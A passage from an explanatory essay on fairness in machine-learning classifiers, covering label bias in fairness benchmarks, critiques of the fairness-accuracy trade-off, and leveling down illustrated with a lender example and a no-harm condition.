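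The ranking of methods therefore changed, but this doesn't show that complex methods overtook simple ones. Only one of the ten methods was a form of group-specific thresholds, and Defrance and colleagues describe the reversal as a general pattern. The reversal could arise just because some methods closed more of the gap than others. In the lender's mislabeling example, the two rules also swap places when the labels are corrected, and a lender could produce either rule with thresholds. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would need to hold the fairness violation constant and then switch labels.

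The dataset is also small, with 856 students. If a fifth of them were in the test set, the margin of error on an accuracy of 70% would be about seven points for a single split. Defrance and colleagues averaged over five splits, which reduces this somewhat. They note that the students' results may also contain some bias.

Fairness methods don't automatically correct biased labels. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) tested several methods on the UTKFace photographs with two levels of label bias. At the lower level, the acceptance gap was 0.062 with ordinary training and 0.068 to 0.099 with four existing methods. At the higher level, it was 0.252 with ordinary training and 0.225 to 0.254 with the same four methods.

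Biased labels mainly undermine the comparison between methods. A method that is a point more accurate than another on biased records could be less accurate on correct ones. Defrance and colleagues consider the Folktables census data free of label bias, so this objection applies less to the main evidence for thresholds, which comes from Cruz and Hardt. It applies more to COMPAS, because that dataset records rearrests, which depend on policing as well as on behavior.

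### Are fairness and accuracy opposites?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the idea of trading fairness against accuracy. If the labels contain past unfairness, so does accuracy measured against them, and the supposed trade-off is between fairness and unfairness, which they call a tautology. They also criticize how papers often discuss the "cost of fairness" but rarely the cost of accuracy, which implies that only fairness needs a justification.

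They have three further objections:

- Equal rates are not always fair. Affirmative action treats groups differently in order to make up for earlier disadvantages.
- Most studies count only immediate effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted the crimes that detention prevents, but not whether being detained makes a person more likely to be arrested later.
- Some researchers suggest collecting more data about disadvantaged groups to improve both fairness and accuracy. This puts more surveillance on people whom the authorities already watch closely.

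The charge of tautology is strongest when the label is someone's past decision, such as whether a loan officer approved an application. It is weaker when the label is an outcome such as income, although discrimination can affect incomes too. Even faulty labels contain some information. In the mislabeling example, the records still correctly show that, in both groups, people with clean credit are more likely to repay.

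A trade-off can also exist when every label is correct, because even perfect predictions violate demographic parity when the groups' true rates differ, as they do in the original lender example. The fairness-accuracy frontier is real for a given set of labels and a given criterion, but it doesn't show what society loses by requiring fairness.

Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers state their moral assumptions and check whether their conclusions change under different ones. Benchmark designers could similarly add several plausible kinds of label error to their data. If a method stayed ahead under all of them, that would be stronger evidence for the method than a lead on the original records.

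### Making one group worse off

A lender can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. This is known as leveling down, and the objection to it is that nobody gains. The lender in the original example can satisfy equalized odds in two ways:

| Change | Loans in A | Loans in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 77% |
| Reject A's applicants with a score of 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
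| Accept two thirds of B's applicants with a score of 0.4 | 60 | 50 on average | 75% |

The first change takes loans away from 20 people in A, 12 of whom would have repaid, and adds none in B. The second gives loans to 20 more people in B. Both have the same accuracy and the same fairness violation, so they look identical in a benchmark that reports only those two figures.

This objection applies to thresholds as much as to complex methods. A fixed number of places gives some protection, because every place one group loses goes to another. The programs Rodolfa and colleagues studied had this protection, but most benchmarks don't fix the number of positive decisions.

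There is little evidence about how often leveling down happens, because many experiments report overall accuracy and the gap without showing who gained or lost. The best count in the studies discussed here comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that fairness methods and other alternatives to ordinary training lowered accuracy in both groups in 39 of 83 cases. This count measures lost accuracy, not lost loans or treatment. Some of the losses may be due to chance, but careless tuning is an unlikely explanation given how they selected the models.

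They call the general danger a "race to the bottom" and propose a no-harm condition. Let $\hat{Y}_0$ be the decisions of a well-tuned unconstrained model. When harm means a higher error rate, a fairer model with decisions $\hat{Y}$ must satisfy

$$P(\hat{Y}\ne Y\mid S=a)\;\le\;P(\hat{Y}_0\ne Y\mid S=a)\quad\text{for every group } a.$$

This condition rules out leveling down in the lender example, because accuracy in A would fall from 76% to 72%. It also rules out giving more loans to B, because accuracy there would fall from 78% to 74%. When scores are accurate, the single threshold already maximizes each group's accuracy, so the condition forbids any change that would narrow the lender's gap. A fairness method can meet the condition only if the unconstrained model has room to improve.

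The lender could define harm differently and require that no group's true positive rate falls. That rule would allow the extra loans to B and forbid leveling down. But the lender would expect 12 of the 20 extra borrowers to default, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a rejection.

Biased labels affect the no-harm condition too. In the mislabeling example, accepting people with clean credit raises true accuracy in B from 50% to 80%. Measured against the faulty records, accuracy in B falls from 75% to 65%, so the condition would exclude the best rule because it appears to harm B.
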